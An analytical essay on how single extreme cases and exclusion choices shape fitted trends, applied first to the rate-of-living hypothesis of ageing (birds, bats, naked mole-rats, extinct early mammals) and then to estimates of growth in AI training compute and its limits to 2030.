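An exception counts most against a proposed rule when the supposed cause is present but the effect is not. For the rate-of-living hypothesis, this would be an animal that burns energy fast and still lives long, even if it falls close to the trend line. A species with twice the usual metabolic rate and a slightly longer life than usual is stronger evidence against the hypothesis than a very long-lived species with a slow metabolism.

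### Leverage, and when to drop a point

A single extreme case can set the slope of the line that people then use to judge it. Statisticians call this power leverage. It depends on how far the case lies from the average on the horizontal axis:

leverage = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / S

Here n is the number of cases, x̄ is the average of x, and S is the sum of (x − x̄)² over all cases. Suppose a biologist plots lifespan against mass on logarithmic axes for three species of 10 grams, three of 100 grams, three of 1 kilogram and one of 10 tonnes. The 10-tonne species has a leverage of 0.81, and each 100-gram species has 0.11. Doubling the 10-tonne species' lifespan would raise the scaling exponent by about 0.05, a large change given that estimates range from 0.15 to 0.3. The same change to a 100-gram species would lower the exponent by only 0.005.

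Leverage also hides errors. When the giant's value changes, the line at that point moves by 81% of the change, so even a badly wrong value leaves a small residual. A better check is to fit the line without the giant and see how well it predicts the giant's lifespan.

Anyone who drops a case needs a reason that they settled on before seeing the fit, and they need to apply it to every other case too. "No documented birth date" is a good reason, because it can remove species from either side of the line. "Unusual animal" is a bad one, because it is usually the fit that makes an animal look unusual. (Analysts face the same choice when they exclude the AlphaGo models from trends in AI training compute.)

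### Birds, bats and naked mole-rats

Birds are the clearest exception. *The erratic mitochondrial clock* (Nabholz, Glémin and Galtier, 2009) reports that birds have metabolic rates 1.5 to 2.5 times those of similar-sized mammals and live three times as long on average. A gram of bird therefore uses roughly 4.5 to 7.5 times as much energy over a lifetime as a gram of mammal. This refutes the strong form of the hypothesis, in which the lifetime total is the same for every species. Bad records or scatter could not plausibly produce such a gap across a whole class of animals.

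Birds also refute the weak form, in which a faster metabolism shortens life, as a rule for comparing birds with mammals, but not as a claim about animals that are otherwise alike. Flight helps birds escape predators, which favours the evolution of bodies that last, and birds might live longer still if they burned energy more slowly. Comparing species cannot settle whether they would. Experiments provide better evidence. For example, rodents kept in the cold lived about as long as others despite using much more energy.

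Exceptions like birds are useful because they separate explanations that usually make the same prediction. Mammal species with a fast metabolism also tend to be short-lived, so it is hard to tell which trait goes with a high mutation rate in mitochondrial DNA. Birds have a fast metabolism but live long, so they should have more mutations than mammals if metabolism drives the mutations, and fewer if long-lived animals evolve protection against them. Nabholz and colleagues found that mitochondrial DNA changes 3.7 times more slowly on average in birds than in mammals, which favours the protection explanation. Among songbirds and their relatives, however, longer-lived species had higher rates, which is the opposite of what that explanation predicts.

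Brandt's bat is a more extreme but less clear case. It has lived up to 41 years, compared with 6 for the similar-sized house mouse. If it burned energy at the mouse's rate when active and burned none while hibernating for half the year, it would still use 3.4 times as much energy per gram over its life as the mouse. To match the mouse's total, it would have to hibernate for more than ten months a year, which counts heavily against the strong form.

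We can learn little about the weak form from this bat, because hibernation lowers its average metabolism. Hibernating bats even provided some of the best evidence for the weak form in Speakman and colleagues' small sample. Other bats are harder to reconcile with it. Meiri and Levin point out that bats and birds have some of the highest metabolic rates of any animals, both at rest and in the wild.

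Birds inherited flight from one common ancestor and bats from another, so the thousands of flying species are not thousands of separate exceptions, but they do seem to be at least two. Matsuda and Makino compared 89 genes from a pathway that regulates lifespan, using the genomes of 132 species. These genes tended to evolve unusually slowly in birds and unusually fast in bats, so the two groups may have evolved long lives in different ways.

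The naked mole-rat, a burrowing rodent, does not fly. Ruby, Smith and Buffenstein (2024), in *Five years later, with double the demographic data, naked mole-rat mortality rates*, report that their oldest animal reached 40 years. A standard formula for mammals, 4.88 × (mass in grams)^0.153, predicts a lifespan of 8.4 years for a 35-gram animal, so this one lived 4.8 times as long as expected. Patel, Rubar and colleagues (2025), in *Longevity through immunity*, put the maximum at over 40 years.

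Critics have questioned the data behind a different claim, made by Ruby's team in 2018, that a naked mole-rat's risk of dying does not rise with age. They said the colony had lost some of its early records. If those were mostly records of animals that had died, the remaining data would make the animals look hardier than they were. The researchers then counted animals only from a date when the records were complete, and later repeated the analysis with five more years of data. The risk still did not rise. The result is less certain at the oldest ages, because only ten animals remained under observation after the last recorded death, at 30.9 years. No other collection is large enough for an independent check.

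*Naked Mole-Rats Demonstrate Profound Tolerance to Low Oxygen, High Carbon Dioxide* reports that the naked mole-rat's resting metabolism is low for its size, so the species fits the weak form quite well. The strong form requires a metabolism 4.8 times slower than normal for a mammal of that weight. *Being cool* gives body temperatures of about 32°C for naked mole-rats and 37°C for wild-derived mice. By the usual formula for the effect of temperature on metabolism, that difference would slow metabolism only about 1.4-fold. Naked mole-rats' metabolism slows further when oxygen is scarce, but Ruby's animals lived in rooms with ordinary air. Unless something else slows their metabolism more than threefold, they are an exception to the strong form too.

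Naked mole rats are also a problem for Harman's explanation, in which free radicals from metabolism wear the body out. According to *The Naked Mole Rat*, their arteries produce more reactive oxygen than mouse arteries do, but their cells are much better at surviving it. This shows that species differ in how much reactive oxygen they can tolerate, even if it is harmful to all of them. A constant lifetime total would require that tolerance to be the same across species.

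### Escala's revised constant

Defenders of a rule can respond to exceptions by adding a variable, and sometimes they are right. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers added an unseen planet to their calculations and found Neptune close to the predicted position. They later tried to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit the same way, but the planet they proposed did not exist.

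The astronomer Andrés Escala (2022), in *Universal relation for life-span energy consumption in living organisms*, added two variables to the rate-of-living constant. His relation can be written as:

lifetime energy per gram = C · a · e^(−E/kT)

Here a is the number of heartbeats per breath, T is body temperature in kelvin, E is an activation energy of 0.63 electronvolts, k is Boltzmann's constant, and C is the same for all organisms. Escala had already proposed that each heartbeat uses a fixed amount of energy per gram at a given temperature. Multiplying this by heartbeats per breath and then by breaths per lifetime gives lifetime energy per gram. The relation therefore assumes that every organism takes about the same number of breaths in its life, which Escala puts at 162 million.

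Escala tested the relation on 277 species, from bacteria to elephants, and the typical error was about a factor of two. In the same data, lifetime energy per gram rises with mass to the power 0.1, or about 100-fold over 20 orders of magnitude of mass, but this trend disappears when the new variables are included. It also counts in his favour that he took the activation energy and the heartbeat ratios from earlier research instead of fitting them to these species.

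However, Escala's claim that the relation eliminates the bird and bat exceptions is too strong. He uses 4.5 heartbeats per breath for all mammals and 9 for all birds, so the relation predicts that birds use twice as much lifetime energy as mammals. Their bodies are 3°C warmer, which adds another 25% and raises the prediction to 2.5 times. Nabholz's figures imply 4.5 to 7.5 times, which is still 1.8 to 3 times the prediction. Escala allows a roughly threefold margin in either direction, so he counts much of the exception as scatter. The article gives no separate ratio for bats. If the mammals' 4.5 applies to them, the ratio cannot explain why Brandt's bat outlives a mouse.

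Some of the supporting examples are also weaker than they look:

- In the main test, Escala gives cold-blooded animals with hearts a ratio of 3. When he checks the number of breaths in a trout's life, he uses 0.5, which brings the total close to the mammals' figure. With a ratio of 3, the trout would have only about a seventh of the mammals' breaths.
- The water flea *Daphnia* has no lungs. Escala calculates its "breaths" by dividing its oxygen use by the energy that his formula assigns to each one. The total is therefore its lifetime energy per gram in different units, and not a separate count.
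- Escala elsewhere uses 15 breaths a minute for humans. At that rate, a person would take 162 million breaths before turning 21. Humans were already an exception in Rubner's table, and *Alternative Animal Models of Aging Research* describes them as the only land mammals that outlive predictions as strongly as naked mole-rats.

*Biological proper time and entropy-cost invariance in cardiac and respiratory lifespan scaling* (Taye, 2026) proposes that each breath has a fixed entropy cost per gram and tests this with measured values. Since mammals have similar body temperatures, a fixed entropy cost is nearly the same as a fixed energy cost, which Escala's relation also requires. The cost looked constant when Taye calculated metabolism from Kleiber's 3/4 rule, because the formulas guaranteed it. With measured metabolic rates for 29 mammals, the standard deviation of the cost was about as large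 as its average. The cost also seemed to rise with body mass, but that trend could be chance (p ≈ 0.11), and it comes mainly from aquatic mammals, which have high leverage because they are large and breathe slowly. Taye kept them in the analysis and reported that the proposed constant had failed.

Taye still regards the energy used per heartbeat as constant. But the supporting table of seven mammals also uses metabolic rates calculated from Kleiber's rule, so it has the same problem.

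Taye's work on bats shows how extra factors can make an exception fit a rule. The theory starts with a standard number of heartbeats per lifetime and multiplies it by factors for hibernation, temperature and outside dangers such as predators. With the first two factors, it gives the big brown bat a lifespan of 55 years. A danger factor of 0.35 reduces this to 19.1 years, close to the actual 19. Two other bats get danger factors of 0.68 and 1.60. Taye says that these come from independent population studies, but the theory does not predict them. The match would be much more convincing if someone had fixed the factors before looking up the lifespans.

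Escala's relation makes predictions that biologists could test by measuring breathing rates. A naked mole-rat that lives 40 years on 162 million breaths must average 7.7 breaths a minute, and a Brandt's bat that lives 41 years must average 7.5, including hibernation. In an earlier paper, *The Principle of Similitude in Biology* (2017), Escala also suggested checking whether population growth follows heart rate in animals such as spiders, whose metabolism is far from the usual pattern. The new variables would explain the exceptions, rather than just accommodate them, if the relation predicted such cases from each species' own measurements without needing a new ratio for each one.

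### Guessing the metabolism of extinct animals

A weak rule does more damage when people use it to infer something nobody can check, as in the dispute over the metabolism of two shrew-sized early mammal relatives, *Morganucodon* and *Kuehneotherium*. In *Reptile-like physiology in Early Jurassic stem-mammals*, Newham, Gill and colleagues (2020) counted growth layers in 34 specimens of *Morganucodon* and 27 of *Kuehneotherium*, and found that the oldest had lived at least 14 and 9 years respectively. They then fitted lines relating lifespan to metabolic rate per gram in 117 living mammals and 55 reptiles, and used these to estimate the fossils' metabolism.

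The mammal line gave *Morganucodon* a rate of 0.36 millilitres of oxygen per gram per hour, and the reptile line gave 0.055. The first estimate is more than six times the second, and choosing between them requires knowing which group the animal resembled, which is what the researchers were trying to find out. But both figures are below 0.63, the lowest rate for any mammal under 100 grams in their data, so they concluded that its metabolism was slow either way.

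Meiri and Levin objected that dividing metabolism by body weight does not remove the effect of weight. Large mammals live long and burn little energy per gram, so a line fitted to mammals of all sizes predicts a large mammal's metabolism per gram for any long-lived animal, even a small one.

The formula that predicts a lifespan of 8.4 years for a naked mole-rat predicts 14 years for a mammal of about 1 kilogram and 41 years for one weighing about a tonne. By the same reasoning, Brandt's bat, which can live 41 years, would have roughly the metabolism of a cow.

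Newham's team had left out bats. Meiri and Levin counted 105 living mammals in the fossils' weight range and found that 36 of them live at least nine years. They suggested that bats live long because few predators catch them, and that early mammals may have been equally safe, since there were no birds, snakes or modern mammals to hunt them.

Newham, Gill and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to: Revisiting life history and morphological proxies for early mammaliaform metabolic rates*, answered that 35 of those 36 species are bats. The other, a mouse-like hamster, reached 9.4 years in captivity, while they estimate that the fossil species would have reached 12.9 and 17.9 years. They added that meat-eating reptiles and a larger relative of *Morganucodon* lived at the same time and could have hunted *Morganucodon*.

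The researchers gave two reasons for excluding bats. The much better one is that the fossil animals clearly did not fly, which anyone can establish without knowing how long they lived. The other is that flying and marine species are known exceptions to the relationship, but removing exceptions because they are exceptions makes any rule look stronger. Even the better reason leaves a gap, because a ground-dwelling animal could also live long for reasons other than a slow metabolism.

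The choice of species changes the statistics too. In Stark and colleagues' full sample of 405 mammals, metabolism had no significant relationship with lifespan after allowing for weight and ancestry (p = 0.23). Newham and colleagues found a significant relationship among the 114 species with wild lifespans, and in their own sample of 117 ground-dwelling species (p < 0.0043). But a significant relationship can still give inaccurate predictions. If that p-value describes the contribution of metabolism alone, a value near 0.0043 means metabolism accounts for only about 7% of the variation in lifespan that weight leaves unexplained. An animal whose lifespan is two standard deviations above normal for its weight would then have an expected metabolism only half a standard deviation below normal.

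The reply favours the idea that the fats in cell membranes affect both metabolism and ageing, and does not defend the rate-of-living hypothesis. A correlation can support an inference about extinct animals without a direct causal link, but only if those animals resembled the living sample in whatever produces the correlation.

Evidence that does not depend on lifespan is more helpful. The openings for blood vessels in *Morganucodon* thigh bones suggest a maximum metabolic rate between those of living mammals and reptiles, although Meiri and Levin questioned whether the comparison measurements were consistent. In *The origins of mammal growth patterns during the Jurassic mammalian radiation*, Newham, Corfe and colleagues (2024) applied the lifespan method to more species but also measured the thickness of the growth layers. All the Jurassic animals grew more slowly when young than the living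 marsupials and placental mammals in the study. That makes a slow metabolism more plausible, whether or not metabolism affects lifespan.

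## Growth in training compute

Newham's team and its critics disagreed mainly about which animals to leave out. Researchers who measure AI training compute have similarly had to decide whether to leave out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems from the AI laboratory DeepMind. Partly because they have treated those two systems differently, the growth rates they have published since 2018 range from less than 1.5-fold to more than tenfold a year.

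### From 3.4 months to fivefold a year

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, made the first of these estimates famous. It compared 15 systems, starting with AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that classified images. From AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero in 2017, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. The analysis attributed this growth to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and employers who were willing to pay for them.

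That cause has a limit, and OpenAI acknowledged that cost would eventually slow the trend. At the time, the hardware for the largest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars. Suppose it cost $5 million, and a dollar bought 35% more computing each year. If compute grew tenfold annually, the hardware for a single run would have cost about $110 billion five years later, a ninth of what OpenAI thought the whole world spent on hardware in a year. By July 2018, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) had examined how long such growth could last. OpenAI thought the trend could last several more years, and that it would be a mistake to be confident it would end soon.

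The 2018 trend seemed to end almost at once. Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled less than once in the three years to 2021, compared with about ten times in the three years before. The largest run Lyzhov knew of was for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Staying on the trend line would have required a run about 100 times larger, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

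In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected data on 123 systems going back to 1952 and found that training compute had doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months since. Epoch AI updated that work in 2024 with three times as many estimates, and its dashboard now gives a separate rate for language models.

| Source | Period | Systems | Doubling time | Growth per year |
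|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 2012–2018 | 15 well-known systems | 3.4 months | 11.5-fold |
| Lyzhov, 2021 | 2018–2020 | The largest few | Over 2 years | Under 1.5-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 2010–2022 | 98 milestone systems | 5.6 months | 4.4-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2010–2024 | Notable models | 5.9 months | 4.1-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2010–2024 | Ten largest at each date | 5.0 months | 5.3-fold |
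| Epoch AI, 2026 | Since 2020 | Five largest language models at each date | 5.2 months | 5-fold |

The first two rates would both have made terrible forecasts. If someone had started from AlphaGo Zero and doubled its compute every 3.4 months until March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, the forecast would have been more than 5,000 times too high. Someone who started from GPT-3 and doubled its compute every two years would have been about 25 times too low. (Lyzhov did not make that second forecast, and argued only that the old trend had ended.)

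The first error arose mainly because the years OpenAI studied were not typical of the years that followed. Having only 15 systems was a smaller problem. When Sevilla and colleagues fitted a line to 31 systems from almost the same years, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, with a 95% interval of 2.8 to 6.2, so OpenAI had described those years fairly well.

For its trend, OpenAI chose systems that were well known, had used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough information to estimate how much. A separate list of important results that had used little compute included the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind nearly all later language models. By OpenAI's estimates, AlphaGo Zero, from the same year, used almost 20,000 times as much compute as the Transformer. The trend therefore described the projects that used the most compute, and an important advance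 could use far less.

### How a system becomes a milestone

Sevilla and colleagues tried to choose systems using set rules. Each system had to learn from data, have published experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to meet at least one notability criterion: more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important advance in performance, or use in a notable setting. The researchers chose papers from 2020 onwards subjectively because these were too recent to have collected many citations. They warn that their sample favours large, recent systems, and think this makes their estimated doubling times somewhat too long.

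They then removed systems trained with unusually little compute for their time. On a logarithmic scale, these systems' compute was more than 2 standard deviations below the average for systems published around the same date. Many of the removed systems came from relatively new areas, such as poker or the card game Hanabi.

A second threshold had a larger effect on the results. The researchers saw a group of very compute-intensive systems, starting in late 2015, that seemed to follow a separate trend. They therefore labelled systems more than 0.76 standard deviations above average in compute "large-scale" and the rest "regular-scale". Compute doubled every 5.7 months for regular-scale systems and every 9.9 months for large-scale ones. The researchers say they first decided by eye which systems were outliers and then chose both thresholds to match.

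Choosing a threshold this way is risky, because some systems will fall above it even if they all belong to one group. In a single normal distribution, 22% of cases are more than 0.76 standard deviations above the mean. In the 2016–2022 data, the researchers labelled 19 of 79 systems (24%) large-scale. A single group would produce about the same share, so the number of large-scale systems is not evidence that they form a separate group.

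Sevilla and colleagues have better arguments for the split. The regular-scale trend has almost the same slope before and after 2016, and companies had begun to spend much more on a few projects. Moving the threshold also makes little difference, with three choices giving doubling times of 10.3, 10.7 and 11.6 months for large-scale systems. But all three estimates depend on the assumption that there are two groups, and the researchers say they are not confident of that.

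In 2024, Epoch AI replaced the large-scale category with its simpler top-ten definition of a frontier model. In the same data, the old definition gives growth of 3.7-fold a year and the new one gives 5.3-fold. Over five years, those rates compound to 690-fold and 4,200-fold increases. The new definition is better because nobody has to judge which points look exceptional, and counting the top five or the top twenty instead of the top ten hardly changes the rate.

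It also selects models by the quantity whose growth it measures, which could create some growth by itself. Suppose that compute typically varies tenfold between models and does not grow. The largest of 1,000 models would still use about five times as much as the largest of 100, because there are more chances for an extreme value. This effect is far too small to explain why the largest language models have grown about 10,000-fold since 2020.

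### The AlphaGo exclusions

Sevilla and colleagues also fitted a trend to systems that set a record for training compute. Including AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero visibly changes this trend, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for it. According to the text, compute doubled about once a year from 2015 to 2022 with the two systems included. The accompanying table gives a doubling time of 8.5 months with them and 7.5 months without them. Over five years, compute would grow about 32-fold at the rate in the text, and about 130-fold or 260-fold at the two rates in the table.

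Excluding the two systems also made the line fit much better, raising R-squared from 0.66 to 0.93. The number of records rose from seven to nine, probably because several later systems had failed to beat AlphaGo Zero and became records once it was removed. With the original seven records, the 95% interval for the doubling time ran from 2.3 to 19.3 months, so the data could not reliably distinguish between these rates.

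Epoch AI also excluded the two AlphaGo systems in 2024. It found that growth at the frontier had slowed around 2018, to 4.2-fold a year without them or 3.3-fold with them. Over five years, the first rate gives 1,300-fold growth and the second 390-fold. Epoch AI left the systems out because they are not typical of modern machine learning. They learned by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, and most of their compute was used to simulate games to generate data. Epoch AI also said that the two systems "single-handedly warp the trend".

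The first reason is reasonable, since a forecaster interested in language models can ignore Go. But it should also apply to similar systems, such as DeepMind's AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which played video games and used large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI names only the AlphaGo pair as exclusions. The first reason has also become weaker because developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models to reason. The second reason, that the two systems distort the trend, supports reporting the result with and without them, as Epoch AI did.

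AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master may not have been outliers. Epoch AI's current table of models lists AlphaGo Zero's training compute at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 480 times less than GPT-3's, and AlphaGo Master's at about 900 times less than GPT-3's. The 2022 paper cited Lyzhov's estimate that GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. The newer figures may leave out the simulated games, but the table includes no explanation for the change.

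On the new figures, AlphaGo Zero ranks only about fifth among the systems released up to that date, and much of the early history changes with it:

- Compute grew about 1,400-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, instead of 300,000-fold. The doubling time between those two systems is 5.8 months, instead of 3.4.
- The largest system in the table as of May 2018 used 8.7 × 10^21 FLOP. GPT-3 used 36 times as much two years later, so Lyzhov's pause of less than one doubling becomes about five doublings.

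Both the unusually fast growth before 2018 and the pause after it therefore depend heavily on how one counts the compute for a single family of Go programs. The older figures are not necessarily wrong. DeepMind had to run those games on real chips, so the games belong in a measure of the total compute a project used. They matter less for comparing how much compute went into adjusting a model's parameters.

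### Testing the rate on later models

It is better to test a growth rate on models that were not used to estimate it. Epoch AI started from GPT-3 and applied growth of four- to fivefold a year. This gives 1–3 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, and 4–8 × 10^25 by December 2023, compared with an estimate of 5 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini Ultra. The matches are close, but they are not really predictions, because the data behind the growth rate included both models.

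Epoch AI therefore repeated the exercise with only the data available before GPT-3. Training compute had grown 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at those rates gives about 0.8 × 10^25 to 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023. GPT-4 falls inside that range, but the top is more than eight times the bottom. A forecaster in 2020 could have got the order of magnitude roughly right without knowing that compute would grow four- or fivefold a year.

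Choosing a narrower group of models can make growth in training compute look much faster. Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year between 2017 and 2024, because they started small and caught up with the largest systems in other fields around 2020. Growth for the largest language models then slowed to about fivefold a year, in line with the frontier as a whole. Compute for OpenAI's five main GPT models grew 10.9-fold a year, but the 90% interval runs from 4-fold to 63-fold. Someone who followed only the GPT models could easily have mistaken this catch-up growth for a lasting rate.

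### Fivefold a year, with less disclosure

Epoch AI estimates that training compute is currently growing fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. After five years, growth at the upper bound would yield almost eight times as much compute as growth at the lower bound. The interval covers uncertainty in fitting the line, but it can't fully account for models whose developers don't disclose their compute.

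Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed frontier models have been limited since early 2025. The largest training run with a known estimate is still that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If training compute had kept growing fivefold a year, a run more than eight times larger should have taken place by November 2026. One may well have, but there is no public record of it.

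Figures on the Epoch AI dashboard suggest the same gap. It lists total growth since 2020 as about 10,000-fold, which takes 5.7 years at fivefold a year. Starting from the beginning of 2020, growth at that rate would have reached this total in autumn 2025, but Epoch AI updated the page in November 2026. This check is rough because the total is a round number, but "fivefold a year since 2020" probably describes the years up to 2025 much better than it describes 2026.

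When developers reveal too little about training compute, researchers have to use indirect evidence. To find models that might have used more than 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI looked for benchmark scores at least as high as those of the weaker models known to have passed that level. This is a sensible way to find candidates, but a high score can also come from better algorithms. Anyone who inferred compute from scores alone would overestimate it for an efficient model, and could not use the estimate to study how compute affects scores.

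Missing models could bias the growth rate in either direction. If developers are hiding larger runs, the true rate is higher than the estimate. If they have stopped making their runs much larger, a list of the five largest models would be slow to show it, because smaller models never enter the list. Smaller models are also poorly covered. Epoch AI says the number of published models well below the frontier could easily be four times its projections, though this affects the trend for notable models more than for the largest ones.

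Even a complete list would leave out much of what developers spend on training. Epoch AI's cost estimates for OpenAI's models cover only the final training run for each released version, not the experiments that prepared for it. Sevilla and colleagues also counted only final runs. In 2024, OpenAI reportedly spent $3 billion on training compute and another $1 billion on research compute. If a developer shifted money from one huge run to hundreds of experiments, its training compute would seem to stagnate while its total use of chips kept growing.

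### Chips, speed and run length

Training compute is a product of three quantities, if one ignores the time that chips spend idle:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × length of the run

Epoch AI estimated how fast each of them has grown since 2018 among the models with the most compute.

| Component | Growth per year | 80% interval | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
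| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 1.50 to 1.91 | 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53-fold | 1.37 to 1.71 | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41-fold | 1.36 to 1.48 | 27% |

These rates multiply to 3.6-fold a year, but the direct estimate for the same period is 4.2-fold. Epoch AI attributes the difference to missing data, since developers may disclose how many chips they used but not for how long, or the reverse. For the models with all three figures, the product grows 4.3-fold a year, close to the direct estimate. Growth of 4.2-fold instead of 3.6-fold a year doubles the total after five years, so the choice of models can matter a lot even when everyone agrees on the definition.

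The three components have different limits. Money and factory output limit how many chips companies can buy, and engineering limits chip speed. Epoch AI finds, based on 38 language models, that run length has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but argues that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile.

The reason is that a developer who waits can start with better chips and better algorithms. Suppose that a developer has a fixed budget and a fixed release date, and that chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g. A run of length L has to start L years before the release, so its useful output is proportional to:

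L · e^(−gL)

This is highest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year and that computing per dollar improves 1.35-fold. Then g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. It would be about 12 months if efficiency improved only twofold a year, and less than 6 months if it improved sixfold. The limit on growth in training compute therefore depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is also assumed to be constant.

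Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If everything else continued as before, growth in training compute would then fall from 5-fold a year to about 3.6-fold (5 / 1.4). Over five years, compute would grow about 580-fold instead of 3,125-fold, and reaching 3,125-fold would take 6.3 years.

This slowdown could happen without any bottleneck in chips, power or money, but developers could avoid it by using more chips, either in larger data centres or spread across several sites. If chips keep getting 1.41 times faster each year, fivefold annual growth with runs of constant length would take 5 / 1.41 ≈ 3.5 times as many chips each year, compared with about 2.5 times as many if runs kept getting longer.

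Comparing individual machines also gives growth in training compute of about 3.6-fold a year for runs of constant length. About 24,000 chips trained GPT-4 in 2022, and a site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster ones in 2026. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the raw speed of the largest training system grows about 3.55-fold a year. With runs also getting 1.4 times longer each year, training compute grows about fivefold a year.

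Other measures of the largest machines show slower growth. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months (2.5-fold growth a year), though its data cover only 10–20% of the world's capacity. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024 (3.3-fold growth a year). Combined with growth in run length, these rates would give 3.5-fold and 4.6-fold growth in training compute a year.

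### Chip supply and money to 2030

The largest training run cannot outgrow the world's supply of chips forever. Growth in chip sales has slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023 to about 2.5-fold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave a doubling time of seven months for total AI computing capacity in January 2026 and nine months for new capacity in October 2026. These are different quantities, so the longer doubling time is not itself evidence of a slowdown. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, however, total capacity will eventually grow at that rate too.

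If the largest training system grows 3.6-fold a year and the world's total capacity grows 2.5-fold, the system's share of capacity grows about 1.4-fold a year. Suppose its share starts at 3% and no developer can devote more than a quarter of the world's capacity to one run. The system would reach that limit in about six years. If run length stayed constant and developers added chips to maintain fivefold annual growth in training compute, the system would reach the limit in about three years.

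The leading developers can still increase their share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half. If the top two started at 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow no faster than the world's total.

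Money is the other constraint. According to the dashboard, training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found slower growth of 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Computing per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying this by the 3.5-fold growth in costs gives 5.2, so most of the fivefold growth in compute comes from spending. At 3.5-fold a year, the cost of a training run would rise from $500 million to $260 billion in five years.

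Investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers have run out of room, quadrupling their compute every year would require investment to more than double every year. Even if investment only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

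Construction times may also slow growth. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning a project and using it. Renting a few thousand chips takes almost no time, building a large data centre takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Investors want to see what one stage earns before paying for the next, so longer projects slow growth. On this estimate, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2035 instead of 2030. Training runs could keep growing fivefold for a year or two by using a larger share of each developer's chips.

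Growth since then has been faster than that argument assumed. Its figure for growth in OpenAI's compute was 2.2-fold a year, but by November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's compute spending was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Its date for Meta's Hyperion data centre was late 2029 or 2030, but the dashboard's current projection is that Hyperion will have more than twice the capacity of today's largest site by January 2028.

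Revenue is helping to pay for the growth in training compute. Josh You and Lynette Bye report in *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in a year, and that Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and then more than tripled in three months. But serving customers also uses chips that could be used for training. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output seems to be growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply it grows three- to fourfold. A developer short of chips may earn more by serving customers than by starting a larger training run.

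The case that growth until 2030 is physically possible is fairly strong. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that chip production could support a training run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, with a range from 10^29 to 5 × 10^30. Starting from GPT-4, fivefold growth a year would reach the low end of that range in mid-2028, the central estimate in late 2029 and the high end in late 2030. Fourfold growth would take about a year longer to reach the central estimate. Factories could therefore probably support roughly the present trend for several more years, but with little spare capacity and only if someone pays for the chips.

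Training compute would keep growing during a slowdown. Suppose it grows fivefold a year for two more years and then 2.5-fold a year, the present growth rate of chip sales. It would still increase about 390-fold in five years. Constant fivefold growth would produce a 3,125-fold increase over the same period, which the slower path would reach a little over two years later.

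## Growth in algorithmic efficiency

If growth in training compute slows, developers can still make progress by improving algorithmic efficiency, which means getting more out of each operation. Forecasters often treat the yearly growth rate of algorithmic efficiency as a second constant, but it is much harder to measure than growth in compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. Part of that range comes from different definitions, since the highest figure also counts improvements developers make after a model's initial training. But researchers who use the same definition also disagree, mainly because they compare different models at different scales.

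### Six image models and one target

The simplest method is to fix a performance target and measure how much computation newer models need to reach it. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) chose the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time. Hernandez and Brown retrained later models from public code and counted the operations each one needed to reach that score.

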